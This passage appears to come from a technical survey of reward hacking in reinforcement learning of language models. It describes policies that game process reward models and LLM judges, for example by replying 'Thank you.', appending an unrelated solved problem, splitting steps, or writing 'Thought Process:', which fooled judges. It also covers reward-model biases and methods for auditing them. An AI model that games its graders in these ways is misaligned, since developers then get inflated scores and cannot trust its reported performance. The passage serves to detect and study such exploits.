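Cheng and colleagues show a response that helps explain the early collapse. The first three of its nine steps only plan the solution and score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six attempt it, make several mistakes, and total −0.17, since this grader can give negative scores. Under the sum, the planning steps receive credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps receive negative credit, including one that scored 0.90. Repeated updates of this kind make planning more likely and solving less likely, until the policy only plans. Under the minimum, all nine steps receive negative credit, and the first incorrect step receives the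 most.

The exploit at step 270 was much like the one in the Qwen run. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or wrote nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that their process reward model works from left to right, so its score for each step can't depend on what comes after. When it scores "Thank you.", it has no information that the response ends there. This policy could solve many of its training problems, so the exploit doesn't arise only when a policy is too weak for its problems.

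The researchers avoided this failure by adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which also raised average accuracy to 53.3%. But a similar run with doubled process rewards failed in another way. At step 361, some responses that the answer checker marked as correct became long and highly repetitive, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The checker compared only final answers, so it kept rewarding these responses despite the repetition. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so their only record of how the collapse began was a log of length and repetition at each step.

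### Appending a solved problem

Some newer graders write out their judgments in words. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained three such graders with 14 billion parameters each. One gives only a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. Another first marks each step as correct or incorrect, and the third also explains each mark. The paper then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, with the final verdict as the reward.

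The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk took, including a coffee stop. The correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, a walking speed it had calculated along the way, then appended a problem about multiplying a two-number matrix by −1/2 and solved it correctly. The grader gave the full reward of 1.0, apparently because it judged the appended problem instead of the given one.

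With either grader that marked reasoning steps, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With the grader that gave only a verdict, training went smoothly until about training step 400 and then collapsed. Accuracy fell to near zero on AIME and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the policy had scored 79% before reinforcement learning. Marking reasoning steps didn't protect against this exploit. It may have made the grader easier to exploit, though one run per grader is too little to establish that.

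Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit with a simple format rule that gave no reward unless the response contained exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. Under that rule, the grader that explained its marks produced a policy with 47.4% average accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the correct answers themselves. So a grader can be useful for training even if it fails completely without the format rule. An audit should test the grader together with the code that checks its input, and record which exploits only the code prevents.

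### More steps, or only one

Rahman and colleagues also tried including the step marks in the reward:

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 or 0, and a response that breaks the format rule still receives no reward. Suppose a ten-step solution has a wrong answer and two steps marked incorrect. It receives 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. If the policy splits the correct steps until there are 40 steps in total, it receives 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. The gain is small, but when every response in a GRPO group has the same verdict, only the step marks separate them, and the rescaling magnifies the difference.

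The policy did learn to split its steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, with separate steps for remarks such as "Similarly, 97_b is another number in base b." Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, so measuring accuracy on this problem would not have revealed the exploit, but counting steps would have. Of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one gave the lowest accuracy across the benchmarks.

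A different formula had the opposite effect. It gave each step a reward of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put the whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that one correct step earns 1/1, while each of ten correct steps earns only 1/10. That can't be the full explanation, because the rewards for the ten steps also add up to 1.

The rest comes from how the training code calculates advantages. It subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward, then adds up the results. If the average is 0.1 and a correct solution earns a total reward of 1, the advantage before any rescaling is 0.9 for a one-step solution but zero for a ten-step solution. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average reward at every step, and their policy learned to write a single, very long step.

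In both projects, then, much of the pressure toward one-step answers came from the learning algorithm rather than the grader. An auditor can check for this by scoring a one-step and a ten-step version of the same solution outside the training loop. If the scores are equal, the exploit doesn't belong on the list of the grader's biases.

### A judge that has the correct answer

Giving the grader the correct answer ought to prevent most of these exploits. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Given the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, it replied yes or no to whether the response matched the reference. The researchers used these verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with a KL coefficient of 0.01.

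Training collapsed, and the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. On 5,000 new questions, the final policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and nearly all its other responses were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct, although it had been instructed to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete.

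Zhao and colleagues then tested whether other judges had the same flaw. They submitted ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, to a range of judges on five benchmarks. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 53.6% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

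Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference answer. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted empty responses, averaged over the ten responses.

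| Benchmark | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning, open-ended questions | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The mathematics results support the explanation well. The judge also made the most errors on the easiest problems, which it would most often solve correctly. But the results on open-ended questions don't fit, since the judge still accepted half the empty responses when it had no question to answer. The results for Llama 3 70B don't fit either. It accepted 83.4% of empty responses on GSM8K and 89.1% on AIME, although it would presumably solve far fewer AIME problems. At least one other mechanism must be involved.

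Training on truncated solutions largely fixed the flaw. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these as wrong and added them to a judge's training set. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted each of the ten empty responses at most 2.9% of the time on every benchmark, even though none of the ten appeared in the new training examples.

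### What a grader's design predicts

None of these exploits required much mathematical skill. In most of them, the policy changed what the grader had to evaluate by leaving out the difficult part, surrounding it with easy steps, or adding an easier problem. The grader's design largely determines which of these earns the highest reward.

| What earns the reward | Cheapest way to earn more | What the policy did |
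|---|---|---|
| Lowest score for step correctness | Write nothing that could be wrong | One opening sentence, "Thank you." or nothing |
| Estimated chance of success at the last step | Look close to a solution | Elaborate but wrong reasoning |
| Sum of step scores | Write safe steps and avoid risky ones | Plans without solutions |
| Share of steps marked correct | Split easy steps | 39 steps instead of 19 |
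| Verdict on the whole text | Include something easy to get right | An appended, solved problem |
| Match with a reference answer, with the question shown | Leave the judge to solve the problem | "Thought Process:" |

These explanations came after the runs, and exploits are easier to explain once they are known. The exploit in the last row would have been especially hard to predict, because the judge rewarded behavior that its instructions plainly ruled out. Even where one can predict the right kind of exploit from the design, one can't predict its wording or how soon a policy will find it.

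The table suggests some quick checks before training. An auditor can give the grader an empty reply, a lone opening sentence, a wrong solution with its easy steps split in two, and a wrong solution followed by a different problem solved correctly. If any of these scores higher than an ordinary correct solution, a policy has a good chance of learning to write it.

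## Describing automatically how the optimized policy's outputs differ

Researchers found most of the exploits described so far by reading outputs or by measuring a feature they already suspected. But a long run can leave tens of thousands of saved responses, too many to read carefully, and a new exploit may involve a feature nobody thought to measure. Language models can do much of this reading. They compare responses from the reference policy and the optimized policy to the same prompts, and write short statements of what is more common in the optimized policy's responses, such as "restates the question before answering".

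### Propose, label and test

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Both policies answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The researcher sets some prompts aside for testing, along with every response to them.
2. A language model, the proposer, reads pairs of responses to the remaining prompts and lists differences.
3. Another step merges duplicates, so that "wordier" and "gives longer answers" become one candidate.
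4. A judge labels responses to the held-out prompts for each candidate, without knowing which policy wrote them.
5. A statistical test compares the labels for the two policies.

The separation between proposing and checking goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). The proposer, a version of GPT-3, could read only five texts from each set at a time. It completed the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1" twice for each of 30 selections of texts, which gave 60 candidates. For some selections, the researchers used only texts whose source a classifier could identify confidently, because the two sets overlapped and a typical text might not show the difference.

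A second model, the verifier, then read 400 random pairs with one text from each set, and judged whether the description fitted the first text shown better than the other. It saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as half if its answer was the same both times. The score estimates how often the description fits the text from the second set better, so 50% means that the description does not distinguish the two sets.

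Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 text-classification tasks for which people had already described how the classes differed. They counted a task as a success if at least one of the system's top five descriptions was at least close to a human one. A 13-billion-parameter proposer succeeded on 4 tasks (7%) without the verifier and on 17 (31%) with it. Fine-tuning the proposer raised this to 33 (61%), and a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter proposer reached 41 (76%). In 31 of those 41 tasks the description meant much the same as the human one, and in the other 10 it was only close.

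The system's description can disagree with the human one and still be correct. Several papers had used one of the datasets as a collection of subjective and objective sentences. The system described the two classes as film review quotes and plot summaries, which is what the dataset's creators had collected.

### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to compare two language models. It expresses each difference as an axis, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, in batches of five, and proposes axes. Two cheaper models then judge which response in each pair is further along the axis. Each judge compares the pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

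VibeCheck drops an axis if the judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, is below 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It also drops axes on which the two models hardly differ. A simple classifier then uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote each response. VibeCheck sends the misclassified pairs back to GPT-4o, which looks for differences that the current axes don't cover.

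This last step is especially useful for an audit because it directs the proposer to whatever the obvious differences don't explain. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 69% of the time after one round of discovery and 80% after three. With a fixed list of ten common differences, it was right 72% of the time, slightly better than after one round.

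An earlier project had used 200 annotators to find ten differences between human and GPT-3.5 answers. VibeCheck found eight of them, although some of the matches are loose. For example, the annotators had noted that GPT-3.5 gave less biased and harmful information, and the matching axis was caution about giving advice. One of the two it missed was that GPT-3.5 may fabricate facts, which would matter a great deal in an audit. Repeated runs can also produce different axes, so a list of exploits shouldn't be based on only one run.

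### Summaries and sparse autoencoder features

Recent work has made the testing stricter. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group prompts by topic and propose one difference per group, typically from 20 pairs of responses. A judge then scores individual held-out responses from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the description of one model or the other. Labeling responses individually, rather than comparing pairs, lets the researcher calculate a rate for each policy, which is necessary for finding an exploit's onset.

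One test of recovery compared a model given an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. The comparison was run four times for each persona, on 35 groups of prompts written for other personas. In every run, at least one group revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. But nearly 99% of the groups produced a statement that passed the statistical test, so about a third produced one that passed without identifying the persona. These statements usually described a related but vaguer trait.

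Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a proposer. An SAE is a network that represents a language model's internal activations at each token as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass all responses through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of which model wrote them. For each of the SAE's 65,536 features, they calculate the share of each model's responses in which the feature is active anywhere, and subtract one share from the other. A language model names the features by comparing phrases that activate them with phrases that don't, and then summarizes the largest differences.

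The method was tested on film descriptions from different genres and on answers to the same questions in different tones. GPT-5 scored each of the top five features 1 if it matched the known difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Comparable methods based on language models cost two to eight times as much, partly because they must process the responses again for each new comparison. The extra cost matters when a run has dozens of checkpoints.

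Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the two approaches. In their language-model method, a model lists the differences in each of 1,000 pairs of responses, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and the model summarizes each group. For each of 500 new prompts, a judge then decides whether a described behavior is more evident in one model's response, more evident in the other's, or absent from both. They report frequency, which is how often the behavior appears, separately from accuracy, which is how often a behavior that appears is more evident in the expected model's response.

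Measuring how often a behavior appears separately from how reliably it identifies the right model is useful because a single combined score can hide very different findings. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model gives a net difference of 10 points, the same as one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time. The first could be a rare, glaring exploit and the second a slight shift in tone.

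In one test, both approaches found the harmful advice given by a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The language-model method's description of it was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%). Only the language-model method detected that responses had also shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. In another test, neither approach found that a model had learned to assume the user was a woman. The behavior barely appeared in the responses, since only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those, the fine-tuned model showed the assumption no more often than the original.

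The SAE method tended to give more literal descriptions than the language-model method. When a newer version of Gemini used more tables, the language-model method described organized presentation, while the SAE method described the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. The literal description may be more useful for describing an exploit, because a program can count pipe characters.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that needs token probabilities from both models, which a researcher doing a diagnostic run already has. It finds the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, relative to the models' uncertainty, and samples continuations from those points. The differences it found were mostly in formatting and minor wording.

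### How often known differences are recovered

| Source | Known difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, best system | Human descriptions of 54 pairs of text sets | 76% at least close, 57% the same |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Ten differences that annotators had noted | Eight found |
| Jiang and colleagues | Film genres and tones of answers | Average similarity of 0.75 and 0.8 |
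| Pope and colleagues | 36 personas added by instruction | Found in every run, by 65% of prompt groups |
| Kempf and colleagues, both methods | Risky advice and a hidden assumption about gender | First found, second missed |

These results aren't comparable with one another because each project chose its own differences and its own standard for a match. Most of the differences were also large and easy to describe. An instruction to adopt a persona can affect every response, while an exploit the policy has only begun to use may affect one in twenty. None of these tests used a policy overoptimized against a frozen reward model, so recovery rates in an audit could be quite different.

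### Testing the differences

Suppose a candidate statement says that the optimized policy restates the question before answering. The judge finds this in 310 of 500 optimized responses (62%) and 105 of 500 reference responses (21%), a difference of 41 percentage points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 500) = 0.028

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction. Both policies answered the same prompts, so a paired calculation is often more precise. For example, if both policies restated the question on 80 of the prompts, the paired margin would be about 5 points.

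The calculation assumes 500 prompts, with one response from each policy to each prompt. Ten responses to each of 50 prompts would also make 500, but the true margin of error would be wider because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

The larger problem is the number of candidates. Testing 40 candidates at a significance level of 0.05 produces two false positives on average if none of the differences is real. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 here. The 41-point difference still passes, at more than 14 standard errors. The correction matters more for smaller differences. If a feature starts at 21% and each policy has 500 responses, the smallest significant rise goes from about 5 points to about 9.

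Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive. A few are acceptable in an audit that will test each finding again, as long as they are a small share of the list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues use, limits the expected share, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/40, and accepts the first k candidates. If ten candidates pass, the least certain needs a p-value of only 0.0125.

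Skipping this step can leave mostly false findings. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several methods in which language models search for patterns in another model's behavior. Without correction, the false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 95%, so nearly every pattern the worst method reported was false. The researchers then used half of each method's queries to find candidates and half to test them with new responses. They also applied a stricter correction, which brought the rates to around their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same total number of queries.

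Their correction is stricter because it remains valid however the candidates are related, which the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't guarantee. Candidates in an audit often overlap, as "longer", "more detailed" and "uses more lists" do. The correction first converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that grows as the p-value shrinks. One of the conversions they allow is

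E = 0.5/√p

Under the basic version of the correction, reporting ten of 40 candidates at a 10% false discovery rate requires each to have an E of at least 40, or a p-value of at most about 0.00016. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold would be 0.025. Madras and colleagues recover some of the lost findings by setting the threshold from the number of candidates tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

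These corrections don't fix errors in the labels. Suppose the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses that restate the question and wrongly labels 10% of the others as restating it. Observed rates of 62% and 21% then correspond to true rates of about 74% and 16%, so the judge's errors have shrunk a 59-point difference to 41 points. Errors that depend on the source are worse because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. For example, a judge that tends to label long responses as flattery will report more flattery from whichever policy writes longer responses.

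A program can check some labels directly. Kempf and colleagues counted the responses that contained tables and found that their share rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, close to their judge's figure of 11.4%. The judge was much less consistent about gender. It labeled one response as assuming a female user and another as neutral, although both contained the phrase "especially for women". A researcher can estimate how common such errors are by having people label perhaps 100 responses from each policy.

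A description can also be statistically significant without being useful. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied SAE features and language-model summaries to training runs in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. It found an unexpected case of reward hacking, and 90% of the SAE feature groups passed an automated test of significance. But in two user studies, most hypotheses written by language models, and even SAE features that seemed interesting and helpful, could be worse than useless to people. Some SAE-based hypotheses did help with later tasks. An audit report should therefore include a few complete responses with each description, so that readers can judge what it means in practice.

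### Controls for descriptions

The simplest control compares the reference policy with itself. The researcher samples two sets of responses from it and runs the whole pipeline on them. Any difference the pipeline reports is a false positive, and if it reports several, something is wrong with the judge or the test.

Comparisons should control for length because a longer response has more chances to contain any given pattern. Suppose each stretch of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of containing a rhetorical question. A 400-token response then has a 34% chance of containing at least one, even if its style is identical to that of a 100-token response. SAE comparisons that record whether a feature is active anywhere in a response have the same problem. The researcher can compare responses within length bands, as in the earlier analysis of rewards, or compare only the first 100 tokens of each response.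 The second method misses exploits that come at the end, such as closing compliments, so it shouldn't be the only comparison.

Some differences from the reference policy are real improvements. To separate these from exploits, the researcher can add a third policy, trained on the same reward model but stopped well before gold reward peaks. Suppose 21% of the reference policy's responses include a worked example, compared with 60% for the lightly trained policy and 62% for the overoptimized one. Almost all of that change happened while quality was still improving. If the shares for restating the question are 21%, 24% and 62%, nearly all the change came later, so restating is a much better candidate for an exploit. This comparison is only a guide, because some exploits begin before the peak and may already appear in the lightly trained policy.

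Comparing successive checkpoints can catch exploits that disappear before the end of the run, like the mild padding in the earlier β sweep. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps the features consistent across checkpoints by training one SAE on activations from the base model and all the checkpoints together, then freezing it. If each checkpoint had its own SAE, feature 500 in one would have no relation to feature 500 in the next. The method reads the policy's own activations at the end of the prompt, before the policy has written anything, so the researcher still has to check whether a change in a feature appears in the responses.

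Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before can also miss gradual changes. With ten checkpoints, a feature that becomes 3 points more common at each step rises by 27 points overall, but each step is well below the 9 points needed in the earlier example. Nine comparisons with 40 candidates each also require 360 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.00014. It's therefore best to compare each checkpoint with the reference policy too.

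The researcher can estimate how many differences the pipeline misses by planting known ones. For example, they could instruct the reference policy to end some responses with a proverb, then substitute these for 5% of the optimized policy's responses. Repeating this with other features and percentages shows how common a feature must be before the pipeline reports it. If a feature is present in 5% of responses, a proposer that reads only 20 has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, but only a 26% chance of seeing it two or more times. The language-model method by Kempf and colleagues avoids this limit by reading every pair, but this takes more compute. Some of the planted features should be odd, because a pipeline that reliably finds a formal tone may still miss strange punctuation.

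### Familiar exploits and strange ones

A proposer can more easily name exploits that people have often written about. Language models are trained on many complaints about padding, flattery and bullet points, so a few long responses may be enough for the proposer to suggest "more verbose". If the optimized policy instead puts the name of a river in every third paragraph, no standard phrase describes it, and the proposer may suggest only "includes irrelevant details". That description is true, so it would pass the test, but it wouldn't tell the researcher what to look for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did not tell their proposer that it was looking for biases, to make it less likely to suggest known ones.

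Merging the proposer's notes can remove unusual findings. If 30 notes mention repetition and two mention a particular string of symbols, a summary will probably keep only the repetition. A researcher can reduce this risk by saving the original notes and reading the ones that didn't fit any group.

A proposer cannot detect some exploits from the text alone. VibeCheck's failure to report fabricated facts is probably an example. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed them because GPT models have the same weakness. Using a proposer from a different model family may help, as may giving the proposer correct answers where they exist.

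SAE features make the search less dependent on what a proposer expects. Jiang and colleagues used them to compare LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, with the language model it was built from. They found that LLaVA-Next sometimes inserted words such as "nobody" where they made no sense, which few people would have thought to check for. In one example, an ordinary refusal ended with "nobody likes a dirty talker".

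The SAE can also miss differences. It learned its features from ordinary chat conversations, so it may have none for the text that a policy writes hundreds of nats from its starting point. About 4,000 of its features had no available description, possibly because the company that released the SAE had removed many harmful ones. A language model names the features, so a strange one can get a familiar name.

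The researcher can estimate how much the descriptions leave out by training two classifiers to identify which policy wrote a response. The first uses only the judge's labels for the confirmed descriptions, and the second uses the full text. If the first is right 80% of the time on new prompts and the second 98%, the policies differ in ways that the descriptions don't capture. The responses that only the second classifier gets right are a good place to look for these differences. Ranking phrases by how much more often the optimized policy uses them also helps, because the ranking will include meaningless strings as readily as phrases like "Great question!"

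## Testing whether a described feature is what earns the reward

A feature can become much more common during training without earning any reward itself. Suppose a reward model gives warm answers an extra point and ignores exclamation marks. If 80% of answers with exclamation marks are warm, compared with 30% of answers without them, the answers with exclamation marks will score half a point higher on average. Training then makes exclamation marks more common too, because GRPO reinforces every token in a high-scoring response.

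A feature can also spread through drift alone, because when β is near zero, nothing counteracts changes that don't affect the reward. If an audit reported exclamation marks as a bias in either case, the developers would waste time fixing it.

To test whether a feature earns reward, the researcher adds it to a response or removes it, changes as little else as possible, and scores both versions (a counterfactual pair) with the frozen reward model.

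### Average reward difference and judge win rate

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues use such pairs to define a bias. For a feature A, they average the difference in reward over many prompts x and many pairs:

R(A) = E[ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ]

A judge also picks the better response in each pair. J(A) is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with A, with ties counted as half. A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

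The definition needs both measures. A positive R(A) may be fine, because a reward model should give higher scores to correct answers. A low J(A) isn't a problem either if the reward model also gives the feature a low score, as it usually should for spelling mistakes.

Wang and colleagues used this definition to search for biases without training a policy. For each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, they sampled responses from six open models and scored them. A language model then proposed features that might explain the scores, and the search improved on these proposals in rounds:

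1. A rewriting model adds each candidate feature to a batch of responses.
2. The reward model and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluate the pairs.
3. The search keeps about 16 candidates with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A).
4. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats.

The method tests 320 candidate features per topic, then tests the best ten again on new prompts. Three rewriting models from different companies make the edits in this second test, so a quirk of one model is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

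### Biases of Skywork-V2-8B

The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. After statistical tests and a manual check, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. To count, a candidate had to show an effect with at least two of the three rewriters, after a correction for testing 17 candidates.

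The table gives some of these results, with one number for each rewriter.

| Added feature | Topic | R(A) | J(A) | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Both |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Both |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Both |
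| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Both |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Reward model only |
| Long bullets instead of short ones | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Judge only |

The redundant spacing surprised Wang and colleagues most. The search reached it through a chain of variations that began with a typo in one sampled response. Typos lowered the reward by 0.40 on average and doubled words by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The typos and doubled words presumably survived selection only because the judge gave them such low scores. A search that kept only features with a positive R(A) would have dropped them and might never have reached spacing.

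The effect of triple spaces also depends on the prompt, ranging from +2.37 points on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics is 0.07, so a test on a broad mixture of prompts would have shown almost no effect.

The quotation from an official was one example of a broader bias. Wang and colleagues described this bias more generally as adding specific, invented details about the made-up event that are "not overtly wrong". Such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the result in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a 93% probability that a labeler would choose the version with the invented details. Wang and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain why the policies trained by Wen and colleagues became more convincing without becoming more accurate, though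 Wen's team used different reward models.

The definition of a bias can miss features that a policy could exploit. "Hope this helps!" doesn't count as a bias because the judge had no preference in any single pair, but a policy could gain almost a point of reward by ending every answer with it.

Encouragement to gather evidence passed both tests, but the result is weak. The reward was higher in two rewriters' pairs and the judge win rate was below 0.5 in two rewriters' pairs, but only one rewriter's pairs met both conditions. It would be safer to require that the same two rewriters meet both.

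### Applying the test to exploits found by training

A policy may never learn some of these biases. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, for example, so a policy might not produce any and get rewarded for them. Conversely, a feature that the policy has clearly learned after a long training run may not be what earned the reward.

To apply the same test here, the researcher removes the feature from optimized responses that have it and adds it to reference responses that lack it. These edits measure different things. Adding a bulleted list to a plain answer might raise the reward by 0.8 points, which would explain why the policy began writing lists. Removing one list from an answer that contains five might change nothing, because the reward model gives no extra reward for the fifth. A researcher who tried only the removal would wrongly conclude that lists never raised the reward.

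The test should use the prompts on which the feature became common, since the effect may reverse on others, as it did for triple spaces. Where possible, a program should make the edit, such as inserting spaces or stripping bold type, because a language model might change something else by accident.

R(A) also gives a rough estimate of how much of the run's gain a feature explains. In the last section's example, the share of responses that restate the question rose from 21% to 62%. If restating raises the reward by 0.3 points, the increase contributed about 0.41 × 0.3, or 0.12 points. If the average proxy reward rose by 2.4 points, restating explains about 5% of the gain. Restating would be a real bias, but some other feature must have produced most of the gain. The estimate assumes that the effect is the same in every response and doesn't depend on other features.

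Plausible descriptions often fail this kind of test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one response above another. They then added each proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both edits moved the reward in the expected direction for only 35% to 38% of the explanations. If any movement in the right direction counts, irrelevant edits would pass both tests about a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that had passed, and these models' explanations passed 38% to 48% of the time.

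Those figures are for single pairs of responses, where noise matters a lot. An audit can average over hundreds of pairs, which makes it much more likely to detect a real but modest effect.

### Edits that change several things at once

A language model asked to change one feature usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate this problem in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much beginning with a vowel affected the reward. That effect should be about zero.

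One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them gives the true effect, which is zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs roughly $60 in total.

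Comparing two rewrites works under two assumptions: the accidental changes don't depend on whether the edit introduces or removes the feature, and their effect on the reward adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it. GPT-4o's spelling corrections satisfy the first assumption because it makes them in both cases.

When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones showed much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. They suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artifact of the simple comparison. The training runs described earlier could still have produced longer responses if the reward models favored the examples and caveats that long responses tend to include, since a policy could raise its reward by adding more of them. In that case, penalizing length alone might leave the preference for examples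 and caveats untouched.

Wang and colleagues compared rewritten responses with the originals, because most of the features were rare in the originals. Any general tidying by the rewriters would therefore inflate the feature's measured effect on the reward. The researchers told the rewriters not to correct unrelated mistakes, and a language model that graded the pairs gave the vast majority 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the target feature. These scores are reassuring, but a grader could easily overlook small changes that affect the reward.

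Some side effects are part of the edit itself. One original response about a conspiracy theory was just "I can't help with that." Adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional makes it several times longer and arguably more helpful. A second rewrite can't separate these effects, because the response always gets longer when the suggestion is added and shorter when it is removed.

A control edit can separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the text it adds. Suppose an optimized response scores 2.0 with two flattering sentences and 1.4 without them, so flattery seems to add 0.6 points. If the researcher replaces those sentences with neutral ones of the same length and the response scores 1.9, then about 0.5 of the 0.6 points in this invented example came from the extra text and only 0.1 from the flattery. This control would be useful for exploits like those Beigi and colleagues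 described, where the reward model barely distinguished flattery from padding.

### The rephrasing test

Instead of editing one feature, a researcher can reword the whole response and see how much of the reward remains. Tiwari and colleagues did this with the policy that learned to write elaborate but wrong mathematics for a Skywork process reward model. On problems from AIME 2025, which the policy hadn't trained on, they compared three average rewards:

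| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.246 |
| Optimized policy | 0.641 |
| Optimized policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing then lowered it to 0.472, a drop of 0.169. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this drop, 43% of the gain, to style and call the remaining 0.226 the content component.

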